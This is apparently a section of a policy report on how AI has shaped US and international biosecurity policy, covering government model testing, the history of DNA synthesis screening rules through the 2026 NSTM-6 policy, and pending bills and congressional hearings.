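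The number of people a pandemic could kill supports her view. An attack that killed 100 people would have to be 10,000 times as likely as one that killed a million to cause the same expected number of deaths. Developers already run many narrower tests, so CAISI would add little by repeating them.

The case for broader testing is that attacks and accidents may involve agents that could never cause a pandemic. Many dangerous agents, including anthrax, don't spread easily from person to person. If they are easier to work with than pandemic agents, a model may become useful for them first, and a test limited to pandemic agents would miss that early warning. Work on both kinds of agent also requires some of the same laboratory skills, so the two sets of tests are harder to separate than Hopkins's advice might suggest.

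GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that accidents are also a risk. AI may lead more people to attempt advanced biology, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. Most of them would mean no harm, so testing whether models help with weapons would miss this danger. GovAI mainly recommends better biosafety, which CAISI can't provide, but CAISI could test whether models give beginners unsafe laboratory advice.

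Hopkins is right that CAISI should reserve expensive tests for abilities that could lead to a pandemic, because a laboratory trial with 150 people could consume a large part of its budget. CAISI can cover other agents and accidents with cheaper sets of questions, and investigate further if a new model does unexpectedly well.

### European powers and international cooperation

Unlike the British and American institutes, the EU has legal power over developers. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, whether from attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

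Signatories must report on a model's risks to the European Commission's AI Office when they put it on the market, and in many cases must let independent evaluators test it. Meta refused to sign. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that covers biology. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act.

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission power, from August 2026, to demand information, test models itself, impose fines and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission does not approve each model in advance, so people may already be using a dangerous one when it acts. Withdrawing an open-weight model would achieve little once thousands of people had downloaded it.

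The AI Office needs outside help to use these powers in biology, so it hired the consortium that includes SecureBio. The office will have to watch for conflicts of interest when the consortium evaluates models from SecureBio's customers.

Cooperation between the institutes is looser. Their international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI reports that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice for evaluations. That month the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but it covered only cyber capabilities.

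The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, gives governments a shared summary of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. It noted that several companies had added biological safeguards to new models in 2025. The report could pass on the companies' concerns about biological misuse to governments but could not independently confirm them.

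## DNA synthesis screening as part of AI policy

Synthesis screening limits what DNA a would-be attacker can buy. Unlike safeguards on AI models, which limit what the attacker can learn, it works whether the advice came from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key chokepoint because it turns a digital sequence into physical genetic material. The White House made screening part of its AI policy in October 2023, but biosecurity specialists had been asking for most of the same measures for almost 20 years.

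### From order to record

A customer orders DNA by sending the supplier a sequence, a string of letters that each stand for one nucleotide, the basic unit of DNA. The supplier's software compares the string with databases of known genes to find sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the method that the US health department (HHS) recommended in 2010. In this method, the software flags an order if part of it matches a regulated pathogen or toxin more closely than anything else in the database. The software also checks the proteins that the DNA could encode, since different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein.

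Suppliers also check their customers. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group founded in 2009, ask customers for their institution and contact details and compare their names with national databases. Anyone who orders a regulated pathogen's DNA must also say what it is for, and the supplier verifies that customer independently.

An expert then reviews each flagged order and accepts it, rejects it or asks for more checks on the customer. This is the expensive step because false alarms are common. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing expert review with an automatic comparison against a preset list, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. They withdrew the proposal within months.

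If doubts remain, the supplier can contact the FBI, whose field offices have weapons of mass destruction coordinators. The 2010 guidance recommended that suppliers keep their records for eight years, the time limit for prosecution under a US law against possessing biological agents without a peaceful purpose.

Suppliers don't have to build all this themselves. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, names three free screening tools. One is the Common Mechanism from IBBIS, the Geneva nonprofit. Another, SecureDNA, began at MIT and compares orders in encrypted form, which protects both the customer's designs and the list of dangerous sequences.

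### Where screening fails

Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify, according to IBBIS data cited in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and the figure doesn't show what share of orders is screened. Mehta and Hopkins write that major suppliers commonly screened by 2024, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. But an attacker needs only one supplier that will fill the order, and a company that skips the checks can charge less and ship sooner.

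*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a fund focused on pandemic risks. The fund wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

A rough calculation shows why that uncertainty would help. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen, that those suppliers catch 90% of dangerous orders, and that an attacker picks suppliers at random. Each order then has a 28% chance of getting through. If the attacker tries three suppliers, the chance that at least one order gets through rises to 63%, but the chance that at least one is caught is 98%. Screening therefore protects people much better if suppliers report the orders they refuse.

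Buyers can also split an order between suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. In a 2024 test by Esvelt and two colleagues, 36 of 38 suppliers provided DNA from which a laboratory could have rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus. According to Zakaria and colleagues, the customer was a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. The IGSC called the study misleading, saying that the suppliers knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened them correctly. If so, a stranger might have found the same DNA harder to buy. Even so, one supplier usually cannot see what a customer has ordered from another.

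A benchtop synthesizer is a machine that lets a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it from a supplier. Someone therefore has to check the customer before selling the machine, or build screening into it. Monrad and colleagues consider securing these machines necessary, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full time.

Most screening software looks for a resemblance to known threats, so it can miss dangerous sequences designed by AI. In 2025, researchers from Microsoft, DNA manufacturers and screening organisations showed that AI-designed proteins could get past some screening tools, then helped develop a patch that caught all but 3% of the dangerous orders. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. The watermark could reassure a supplier only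 about designs from tools that use it.

### What specialists wanted before AI policy

Concern about synthetic DNA grew after 2002, when scientists in New York reported making poliovirus without starting from live virus. In 2004 George Church, a Harvard geneticist, proposed screening every DNA order and licensing synthesis machines. He also suggested a clearinghouse to check for related orders placed with different suppliers. In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to buy a short piece of smallpox DNA.

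In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended mandatory common standards for screening, customer checks and records. It also recommended requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that followed those standards. Officials instead chose voluntary guidance, which was easier to update and needed no regulator. HHS's draft guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), was meant to stop people with ill intent from exploiting commercial DNA synthesis.

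HHS issued the final guidance in 2010. A 2015 review from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most suppliers complied. It still argued that a funding condition would give companies a strong incentive to comply, because federally funded researchers made up a large part of their market.

Some experts also became more supportive of binding rules. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins welcomed the 2010 guidance but opposed calls for stricter oversight. In 2021 she testified in favour of a Maryland bill to certify DNA suppliers, but its sponsors later withdrew it. In August 2022 California passed a law that had its state university system write guidance on buying DNA from suppliers with safeguards.

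HHS had meanwhile been revising its own guidance. Its draft of April 2022 shortened the stretch of DNA to be checked from 200 nucleotides to 50 and extended the guidance to RNA, benchtop machines and dangerous sequences from unregulated organisms. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months later, so fear of chatbots cannot explain these changes. The final version, published in October 2023, was still voluntary. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary by the HHS office responsible, says that makers of benchtop machines should identify sequences of concern before synthesis and verify their customers.

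### Screening enters AI policy

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI the same month. Section 4.4 treated the combination of AI and biotechnology as a pressing security risk and divided the work on screening among several agencies:

- OSTP, the White House science office, would write a framework for screening.
- NIST would work with industry on technical standards and ways to check that suppliers met them.
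- Agencies that fund life sciences research would make their grantees buy only from suppliers that followed the framework.
- The Department of Homeland Security would develop stress tests of the screening systems and recommend improvements every year.

The order adopted the funding condition that the advisory board had recommended almost 17 years earlier. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a paper by specialists working on the Common Mechanism, called this "a welcome development".

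OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on April 29, 2024, six months after the order. OSTP presented it as a way to gain AI's benefits in synthetic biology by managing its risks. From April 26, 2025, federally funded researchers would have to buy DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that declared they followed the framework.

The framework had two stages, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's (2025) explanation for suppliers. Suppliers were first to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides. From October 13, 2026, they would have to check every stretch of 50 nucleotides and also look for short pieces that could form a longer dangerous sequence.

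OSTP narrowed the framework in September 2024 in response to scientists' comments. The April version covered any sequence found only in a regulated pathogen or toxin, while the new one covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The change probably spared suppliers many false alarms, but it required them to know what each gene does.

Nobody checked whether the suppliers' declarations were true. NIST and the Department of Homeland Security had not produced the standards and stress tests by the time President Trump revoked the order.

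### Revocation and a long gap

The framework remained in place after the order behind it was revoked in January 2025, but Mehta and Hopkins say the revocation put its standing in question. On May 5, nine days after the funding condition was due to begin, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. The order withdrew the framework and gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace it. It also called for a strategy, due that November, to extend screening to research without federal funding.

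Biden's and Trump's orders had similar goals for DNA synthesis screening. Biden's order asked for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, quotes the same words from Trump's order and strongly supports the approach. Trump's order put more emphasis on enforcement and placed screening under biological research policy instead of AI policy.

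Two months later, in July 2025, screening appeared in another AI document, America's AI Action Plan. Epstein and colleagues write that the plan showed sequence and customer screening were still priorities for the administration. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns on AI policy, also cites a White House memo on research budgets that included screening. But neither document was the replacement Trump had ordered, and the August deadline passed without one.

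Researchers were unsure which rules applied. The 2023 guidance might still have been in effect, since the 2024 framework had never explicitly cancelled it, but some researchers thought it no longer applied. ASPR's official web page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. In a June letter published by his office (2026), Senator Ossoff asked OSTP whether the administration was considering tighter rules and whether it needed any new powers from Congress.

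### The 2026 national policy

The White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. It is called the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6, and its requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, reaching full force in October 2027. (A separate policy from July, described in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), covers high-risk research.)

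NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers from an approved "Adherent Supplier". Suppliers must send every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screener that NIST has verified. They must also check their customers' identities and keep records for at least eight years. When a screener flags an order, it will alert the FBI or another federal authority directly, while suppliers report any concerns they cannot resolve.

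NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past their checks. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a research training provider, says HHS will publish the list of approved suppliers in coordination with the agriculture department.

| Policy | Force | Shortest length checked | Who checks the supplier's screening |
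|---|---|---|---|
| HHS guidance, 2010 | Voluntary | 200 nucleotides | Nobody |
| HHS guidance, 2023 | Voluntary | 50 nucleotides | Nobody |
| OSTP framework, 2024 | Condition of federal research funding from April 2025; withdrawn in May 2025 | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | The supplier |
| NSTM-6, 2026 | Condition of federal life sciences funding, in full by October 2027 | 50 nucleotides | NIST |

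The rules for benchtop machines are also stricter than in the 2024 framework, which governed only their sale. A new machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

Institutions that break the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. Compliance also affects federal payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Universities will therefore have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy. Suppliers face less direct pressure, because those that stay off the HHS list lose their federally funded customers but can still sell to others.

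Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science. Esvelt also welcomed the policy but pointed out that its requirement doesn't cover pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides. 王 reports that Gronvall is concerned about the benchtop machines already in laboratories, since the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to replace them or buy them back.

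A lack of funding may weaken the policy. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubted that the agency would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. If NIST is slow to verify screeners, the government will have to delay the purchasing rule or leave researchers with few approved suppliers.

The largest gap in screening is among buyers without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that they account for 25% of research on human pathogens in the US. A supplier that also serves federally funded buyers may screen everyone, but one that doesn't has little reason to pay for screening. NSTM-6 says that agencies should encourage screening of all orders but doesn't explain how. Bills before Congress would make it mandatory.

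### Screening policy in other countries

The British government published screening guidance in October 2024 for suppliers, manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers, and customers. Under the guidance, suppliers should verify every customer and ask them to update their details every 18 months. Compliance is voluntary, and Mehta and Hopkins note that the UK has nothing comparable to the American funding condition.

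The EU proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. Every company selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU would have to screen orders from all customers, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. Fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the Act in 2027. It would then cover the private buyers that NSTM-6 leaves out.

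New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would make DNA synthesis screening mandatory and create offences for breaking the rules. The bill stalled because of a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, which are largely unrelated to screening.

American rules may still affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers have good reason to meet American standards. China has no national guidance on screening, but BGI and Tsingke, two of its major suppliers, take part in the IGSC. This influence is weaker where suppliers rarely sell to Americans. In 15 African countries that IBBIS studied, researchers reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used.

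### Did the link to AI help?

Executive Order 14110 probably sped up the funding condition, which the government might well have adopted later without AI. Earlier administrations had left the 2006 recommendation unfulfilled, whereas OSTP produced a framework within six months of the order. But interest in screening had been growing for other reasons. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. Of those 18, six came before Biden's order and only four have AI in their titles. Mehta and Hopkins also credit the COVID-19 pandemic, intelligence about foreign weapons programmes and support from DNA manufacturers.

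Linking screening to AI policy also exposed it to repeal. Trump's administration revoked Biden's AI order, then asked for stronger screening less than four months later, so opposition to screening is unlikely to have been the reason for the revocation. Screening lost its legal basis because it was part of an AI policy that the new president rejected. Something similar happened in New Zealand, where the unrelated dispute was about genetically modified organisms.

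AI explains only part of the delay, however. Trump withdrew the framework through an order on biological research, and the government then missed that order's deadline by fifteen months. Mehta and Hopkins blame staff and budget cuts for holding up important biosecurity work at HHS. Under Biden's schedule, the 50-nucleotide rule would have begun in October 2026, a year before NSTM-6 reaches full force. The later policy is better because it replaces suppliers' own declarations with verification.

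Both policies depend on the president, which is their deeper weakness. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, published by ARI in July 2025, warned of "policy whiplash between administrations" unless Congress put screening into law. A future president could also revise or withdraw NSTM-6, whether or not it is described as AI policy.

AI has changed the reasons for the rules more than their content. Church and the advisory board had already proposed screening every order, checking customers and using research funding to enforce the rules. The clearest technical reason AI adds is that it can be used to design sequences that screening tools may miss, which makes it important to test the tools against new designs and update them often. The argument that chatbots will enable more people to use synthetic DNA is weaker, because it is still uncertain how much they help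 people with laboratory work.

AI also brought screening powerful supporters. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. Other signatories included leaders of American DNA manufacturers, scientists and, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), former White House officials. Screening is a convenient cause for AI companies because DNA suppliers and their customers bear most of its cost. The companies may still be right, but the manufacturers' support is more significant because the rules would apply to them.

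The case for screening depends only partly on AI. Epstein and colleagues describe three views among specialists. Some think existing laboratory oversight is enough and screening is largely for show. Others value screening because common standards protect the DNA industry from liability and the consequences of a disaster. Only the most worried group's argument relies heavily on AI, which they say could help a malicious person engineer a pandemic.

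AI could eventually make screening less useful. Monrad and colleagues write that AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate unless they are patched further, and that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough because there are new ways to assemble short pieces of DNA. They are optimistic about better software and tighter control of benchtop machines, but they are also starting work on other parts of the supply chain, such as contract laboratories and live pathogens. They say they would give screening a lower priority if it became less reliable than they had hoped.

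## Bills in Congress that join AI and biosecurity

NSTM-6 applies only to recipients of federal life sciences funding. Requiring every company that sells synthetic DNA to screen its orders would almost certainly take an act of Congress, which a later president could not undo alone. Members have introduced bills to require screening since 2023, but none has become law.

The bills that join AI and biology, whether in their text or only in their supporters' arguments, fall into three groups. Biosecurity bills would regulate or study biological risks, and their supporters often cite AI as the reason to act quickly. AI bills cover models in general and include a clause on biological weapons. The bill to put CAISI into law is one example. Data bills would organise biological data so that developers can train better models on it.

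| Bill | Introduced | Main duty and responsible body | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act (H.R. 4702, S. 2400) | July 2023, by Rep. Eshoo (D) and Sen. Markey (D) | Health department to make screening mandatory | Expired January 2025 |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029) | April 2025, by Reps. Salinas (D) and McCormick (R) | NIST to develop voluntary screening standards | Passed the House in July 2026; in Senate committee |
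| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | January 2026, by Sens. Cotton (R) and Klobuchar (D) | Commerce Department to make screening mandatory | In Senate committee |
| S. 3952 | First half of 2026 | NIST to develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, with a clause on weapons | Not enacted |
| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (S. 4069, H.R. 7907) | First half of 2026, with sponsors from both parties | NIST to set standards for biological datasets used in AI | Not enacted |
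| S. 4363 | First half of 2026 | Next federal biodefence threat assessment to cover engineering biology | Not enacted |
| H.R. 10197 | August 2026, with sponsors from both parties | Tighter security for DNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce | In House committee |

### The bills of 2023 and 2024

Mehta and Hopkins list two screening bills introduced in the week before Amodei's Senate testimony of July 25, 2023, so his warning cannot have prompted them. Senators John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act. Eshoo, who had written to the White House about AI and biosecurity the previous autumn, introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act with Senator Ed Markey. Their bill would have gone further by making screening mandatory, setting up a way to verify it, and restricting federal agencies to approved suppliers, but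 both lead sponsors were Democrats, and Republicans controlled the House.

Two other bills from that July dealt with AI directly, though neither would have restricted what anyone could build or sell. The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act would have required the health department's preparedness office to study whether AI could help people develop pathogens or weapons. The other would have required the department to write a public health strategy for threats from AI.

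Small bills like these rarely get their own vote, so sponsors try to attach them to larger ones. The obvious choice was the renewal, due in 2023, of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the main federal law on preparing for health emergencies. Parts of that law lapsed at the end of September 2023, and the two parties did not agree on a full renewal before the Congress ended in January 2025, when the smaller bills also expired.

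In August 2024, Representatives Yadira Caraveo and Rich McCormick introduced a more modest bill, under which NIST would develop voluntary screening standards. Caraveo lost her seat that November. Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat whose district includes the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, then reintroduced the bill with McCormick as H.R. 3029.

### What S. 3741 would require

Mehta and Hopkins call S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The bill would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to issue binding rules. The rules would apply to anyone who makes synthetic DNA or RNA and sells it to people in the US, including foreign companies, and to makers and resellers of synthesis machines. They would apply regardless of who paid for the customer's research.

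Under the rules, Commerce would keep a list of sequences of concern, with a fast way to add new ones provisionally. Suppliers would check orders against the list and verify each customer's identity and legitimacy. They would also send information about suspicious orders, in a form that protects privacy, to a central system run by Commerce or an independent organisation. The system would check for customers who split a dangerous order between suppliers.

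Commerce would audit suppliers and test them at random intervals by having people try to get past their checks. A supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. Losing that status would matter commercially, because nobody who receives any federal funds, not just life sciences funding, could buy from an unapproved supplier.

The attorney general could sue suppliers that broke the rules. A court could order them to stop, or award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company. Both limits would rise with inflation. The EU's proposed maximum fine of 5% of annual revenue would be higher for any company with revenue above $15 million. A large manufacturer could afford $750,000, so a court order or the loss of federally funded customers would probably deter it more.

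The bill would reduce the burden on legitimate business by letting suppliers offer faster reviews to universities with good records and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products. The Commerce Department would have to revise the rules at least every two years. The bill sets no minimum length for the sequences that suppliers must check, so the department could change the length as technology improved.

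The bill's main technical weakness is its reliance on a list. Mehta and Hopkins warn that list-based screening may quickly become obsolete as AI makes it easier to design sequences that escape it. The bill partly addresses this by having NIST study models that predict what a sequence does from the sequence itself. But it authorises no money for NIST or Commerce to do the new work. It also needs redrafting because the clause on lawsuits cites a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist.

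### The sandbox and the review

S. 3741 describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader biosecurity strategy. Two further provisions are meant to produce that strategy.

Within a year, NIST would set up a "governance sandbox," a controlled setting in which officials and companies can try out a new tool or rule before anyone has to rely on it. For example, NIST could test a screening method with several suppliers and count the false alarms. It would report each year on which approaches looked promising.

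OSTP, the White House science office, would have 90 days to assess which agencies hold powers over biosecurity and biosafety, where those powers overlap or leave gaps, and how to improve them. It would also have to tell Congress whether some powers should move to a single body. OSTP would have to start carrying out its plan within about six months of enactment, using any useful lessons from the sandbox, but the sandbox might not exist by then because NIST would have a year to set it up.

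S. 4363 overlaps with this review. Under the bill, the next federal biodefence threat assessment could cover the risks of engineering biology and how to modernise the relevant powers and programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Like the 2023 risk assessment bill, S. 4363 would produce a study and leave any new rules to later legislation.

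### Biotechnology in the text, AI in the campaign

S. 3741 does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Its opening findings are that biotechnology is advancing quickly, that the US could lose its lead to foreign adversaries, and that federal powers are scattered among too many agencies. The part closest to AI is a finding that people are getting better at designing new sequences.

The press release from Senator Tom Cotton's office, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), does not mention AI. In it, Cotton argued that American biotechnology needed protection from both "bad actors" and "outdated federal policies". The endorsers he listed came from biotechnology and included Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies, Ginkgo Bioworks and NSCEB, the congressional commission on biotechnology.

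AI groups presented the bill as a response to AI. In *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, Rocco announced that ARI, the AI policy group, had endorsed it. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said there were virtually no binding federal standards to stop people from designing pathogens with AI's help and ordering the DNA online. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs later endorsed the bill.

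S. 3741 does not mention AI, so senators who distrust predictions about AI can vote for it without accepting any of them. The law would still make sense if chatbots turned out to give little uplift. It would require suppliers to check their customers and submit to surprise tests, but it would place no new duties on AI companies, even if a company's model helped someone design the sequence being ordered.

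### The open letter of June 2026

The Institute for Progress and FAI published their open letter late on June 3, 2026. The heads of the leading AI companies signed it, as did people who rarely agree about AI. These included Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*; Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a prominent critic of technology companies; and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a group that releases open models. Other signatories included former White House biosecurity officials from administrations of both parties and Emily Leproust, the chief executive of Twist.

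The signatories asked Congress to make screening mandatory for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA and for the machines that make them. They also wanted suppliers to keep records of orders and sequences, so that investigators could trace a threat that had evaded screening, even when no single order had looked suspicious. Unlike NSTM-6, S. 3741 does not explicitly require suppliers to keep such records, although Commerce could probably add that requirement through its rules.

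The letter makes only modest claims about AI. It notes that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, but calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". It adds that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", because scientists and governments recognised the risk decades ago.

This explains how such different people could sign. People who think chatbots are overrated can still worry about a company that ships pathogen DNA to strangers, and people who expect AI to become far more dangerous can see screening as a barrier that still works when a model's safeguards fail. Screening also doesn't restrict the release of open models, so supporters of open models give up nothing by backing it. Congress can therefore infer little from the agreement about whether the same people would support rules for AI models.

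The signatories wanted a law "this session". They also suggested that states consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines to avoid a patchwork of conflicting laws. By then Assemblymember Alex Bores had introduced a screening bill in New York, and Marc Berman one in California. The risk of a patchwork is a familiar objection to state bills. According to Epstein and colleagues, the Maryland Tech Council opposed Maryland's screening bill in 2021 because it thought the matter needed federal regulation. If several states pass laws, companies will have another reason to want one national rule.

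### The standards bill that passed the House

H.R. 3029 is the only one of the screening bills to have passed either chamber. The Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) shows that the House approved it on July 20, 2026, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority and limits debate. Only two members spoke, both in favour.

NIST would research how to make screening more accurate, how to secure databases of dangerous sequences and how suppliers could show that their systems work. It would also bring together companies, universities, nonprofits and customers to agree on best practices, then report to Congress within 18 months of the group's first meeting. The bill would set aside $5 million a year for this work from 2027 to 2031, out of money authorised for NIST's laboratories. It would also add the risks of using AI in engineering biology to the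 subjects on which NIST develops standards.

The arguments on the floor were mostly about industry. Salinas mentioned AI systems that design DNA sequences, but spent more of her speech on medicines, jobs and American competitiveness. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, stressed that the bill "does not create a new regulatory regime". After the vote, the committee promoted the bill as a way to improve biosecurity "without new federal mandates".

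A supplier that screens nothing could therefore ignore H.R. 3029. The bill has become more useful since November, however, because NSTM-6 gives NIST much similar work without guaranteeing funding. An authorisation of $5 million a year would not guarantee funding either, but it would make it easier for Congress to provide. The consortium's report would probably come too late to shape the first standards, since NSTM-6 takes full effect in October 2027.

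According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, the Senate received the bill the day after the House vote and sent it to its Commerce Committee. S. 3741 had been in the same committee since January.

### AI bills with a biological clause

S. 3952 is mainly about AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST would establish standards and evaluation tools to support AI research and promote innovation. The bill also contains provisions to guard against the unintended use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and other threats.

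A clause like this gives biosecurity a place in a larger bill that more members care about. But negotiators can easily drop it, or it can leave so much to NIST that its effect depends on who runs the agency. The biosecurity bills are narrower but more exact. S. 3741, for example, specifies who must check what, how officials would test them, and what happens to a supplier that fails.

The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has not enacted a law establishing broad regulatory authority over AI, either in general or in the biological sciences. There is also no single federal law with enforceable penalties that covers all of biosafety and biosecurity. The Federal Select Agent Program has such penalties but applies only to certain dangerous agents and toxins.

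### Bills to give AI more biological data

The data bills are meant to make AI better at biology. S. 4069 would have NIST write definitions, standards and frameworks so that certain biological datasets are ready for use in AI models. The Web of Biological Data Act (H.R. 9307, S. 4770) would create a single point of entry to high-quality biological data, especially data that the federal government manages or funds. Its sponsors include Republican Senator Todd Young, who chairs NSCEB, and Democratic Senator Alex Padilla.

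NSCEB (2026) argues in its August newsletter that the second bill would help the US compete with China by letting researchers spend less time cleaning data and more time training models and designing new biological functions. A third bill, the *SCALE Biology Act*, covers standards and calibration for engineering biology and went to the House Science Committee in May (LegiScan, 2026). Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs endorsed all three bills and S. 3741.

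The two companies build biological models, so they have an obvious interest in better data, though the same data could also improve vaccines and the software that recognises dangerous sequences. But biosecurity specialists have argued for withholding some biological data from AI training. Soice and colleagues wanted developers to leave out the most dangerous publications, and a programme that gathers federal data in one place could work against that. Congress would need to decide which datasets to leave out, or limit to approved users, before NIST made them easier to train on.

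### Two hearings

On December 17, 2025, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*. The committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) gives excerpts chosen by the Republican majority. John Joyce, the physician who chaired the subcommittee, praised AI's promise for drug discovery and said the government must keep checking whether its safeguards were adequate.

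At a hearing, Representative Russ Fulcher asked what Congress should do beyond Trump's May order on biological research. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, one of the witnesses, replied that Congress could make synthesis screening mandatory nationwide. She also suggested asking OSTP about overdue policies on dangerous research. S. 3741 was introduced in the Senate six weeks later, though NSCEB had recommended screening rules well before the hearing.

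The other excerpts are about detection. Dan Crenshaw asked how AI could do good, and Diana Harshbarger asked about early warning signs of misuse. The witness McKnight answered both by describing technology he worked on, which sequences DNA from places such as airports and estimates whether someone has engineered it. He had a commercial reason to recommend it, but it would also help against a natural outbreak or a pathogen made without AI.

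The hearing on September 16, 2026, put more weight on economic competition. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026) is subtitled *Securing U.S. Leadership in a Global Race*. McCormick, the co-sponsor of H.R. 3029, chaired the subcommittee. The witnesses were Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, Joshua Hodges of the Hoover Institution and Gronvall of Johns Hopkins. None came from an AI developer or a DNA manufacturer, although a screening law would directly affect the manufacturers.

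### Why no mandatory screening law has passed

Organised opposition does not seem to be the main reason. Large DNA manufacturers support a mandate because it would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks. Some specialists think existing laboratory oversight is enough, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that compliance costs could favour large suppliers over small ones. Congress has barely begun to debate these questions of whether and how to write the rules.

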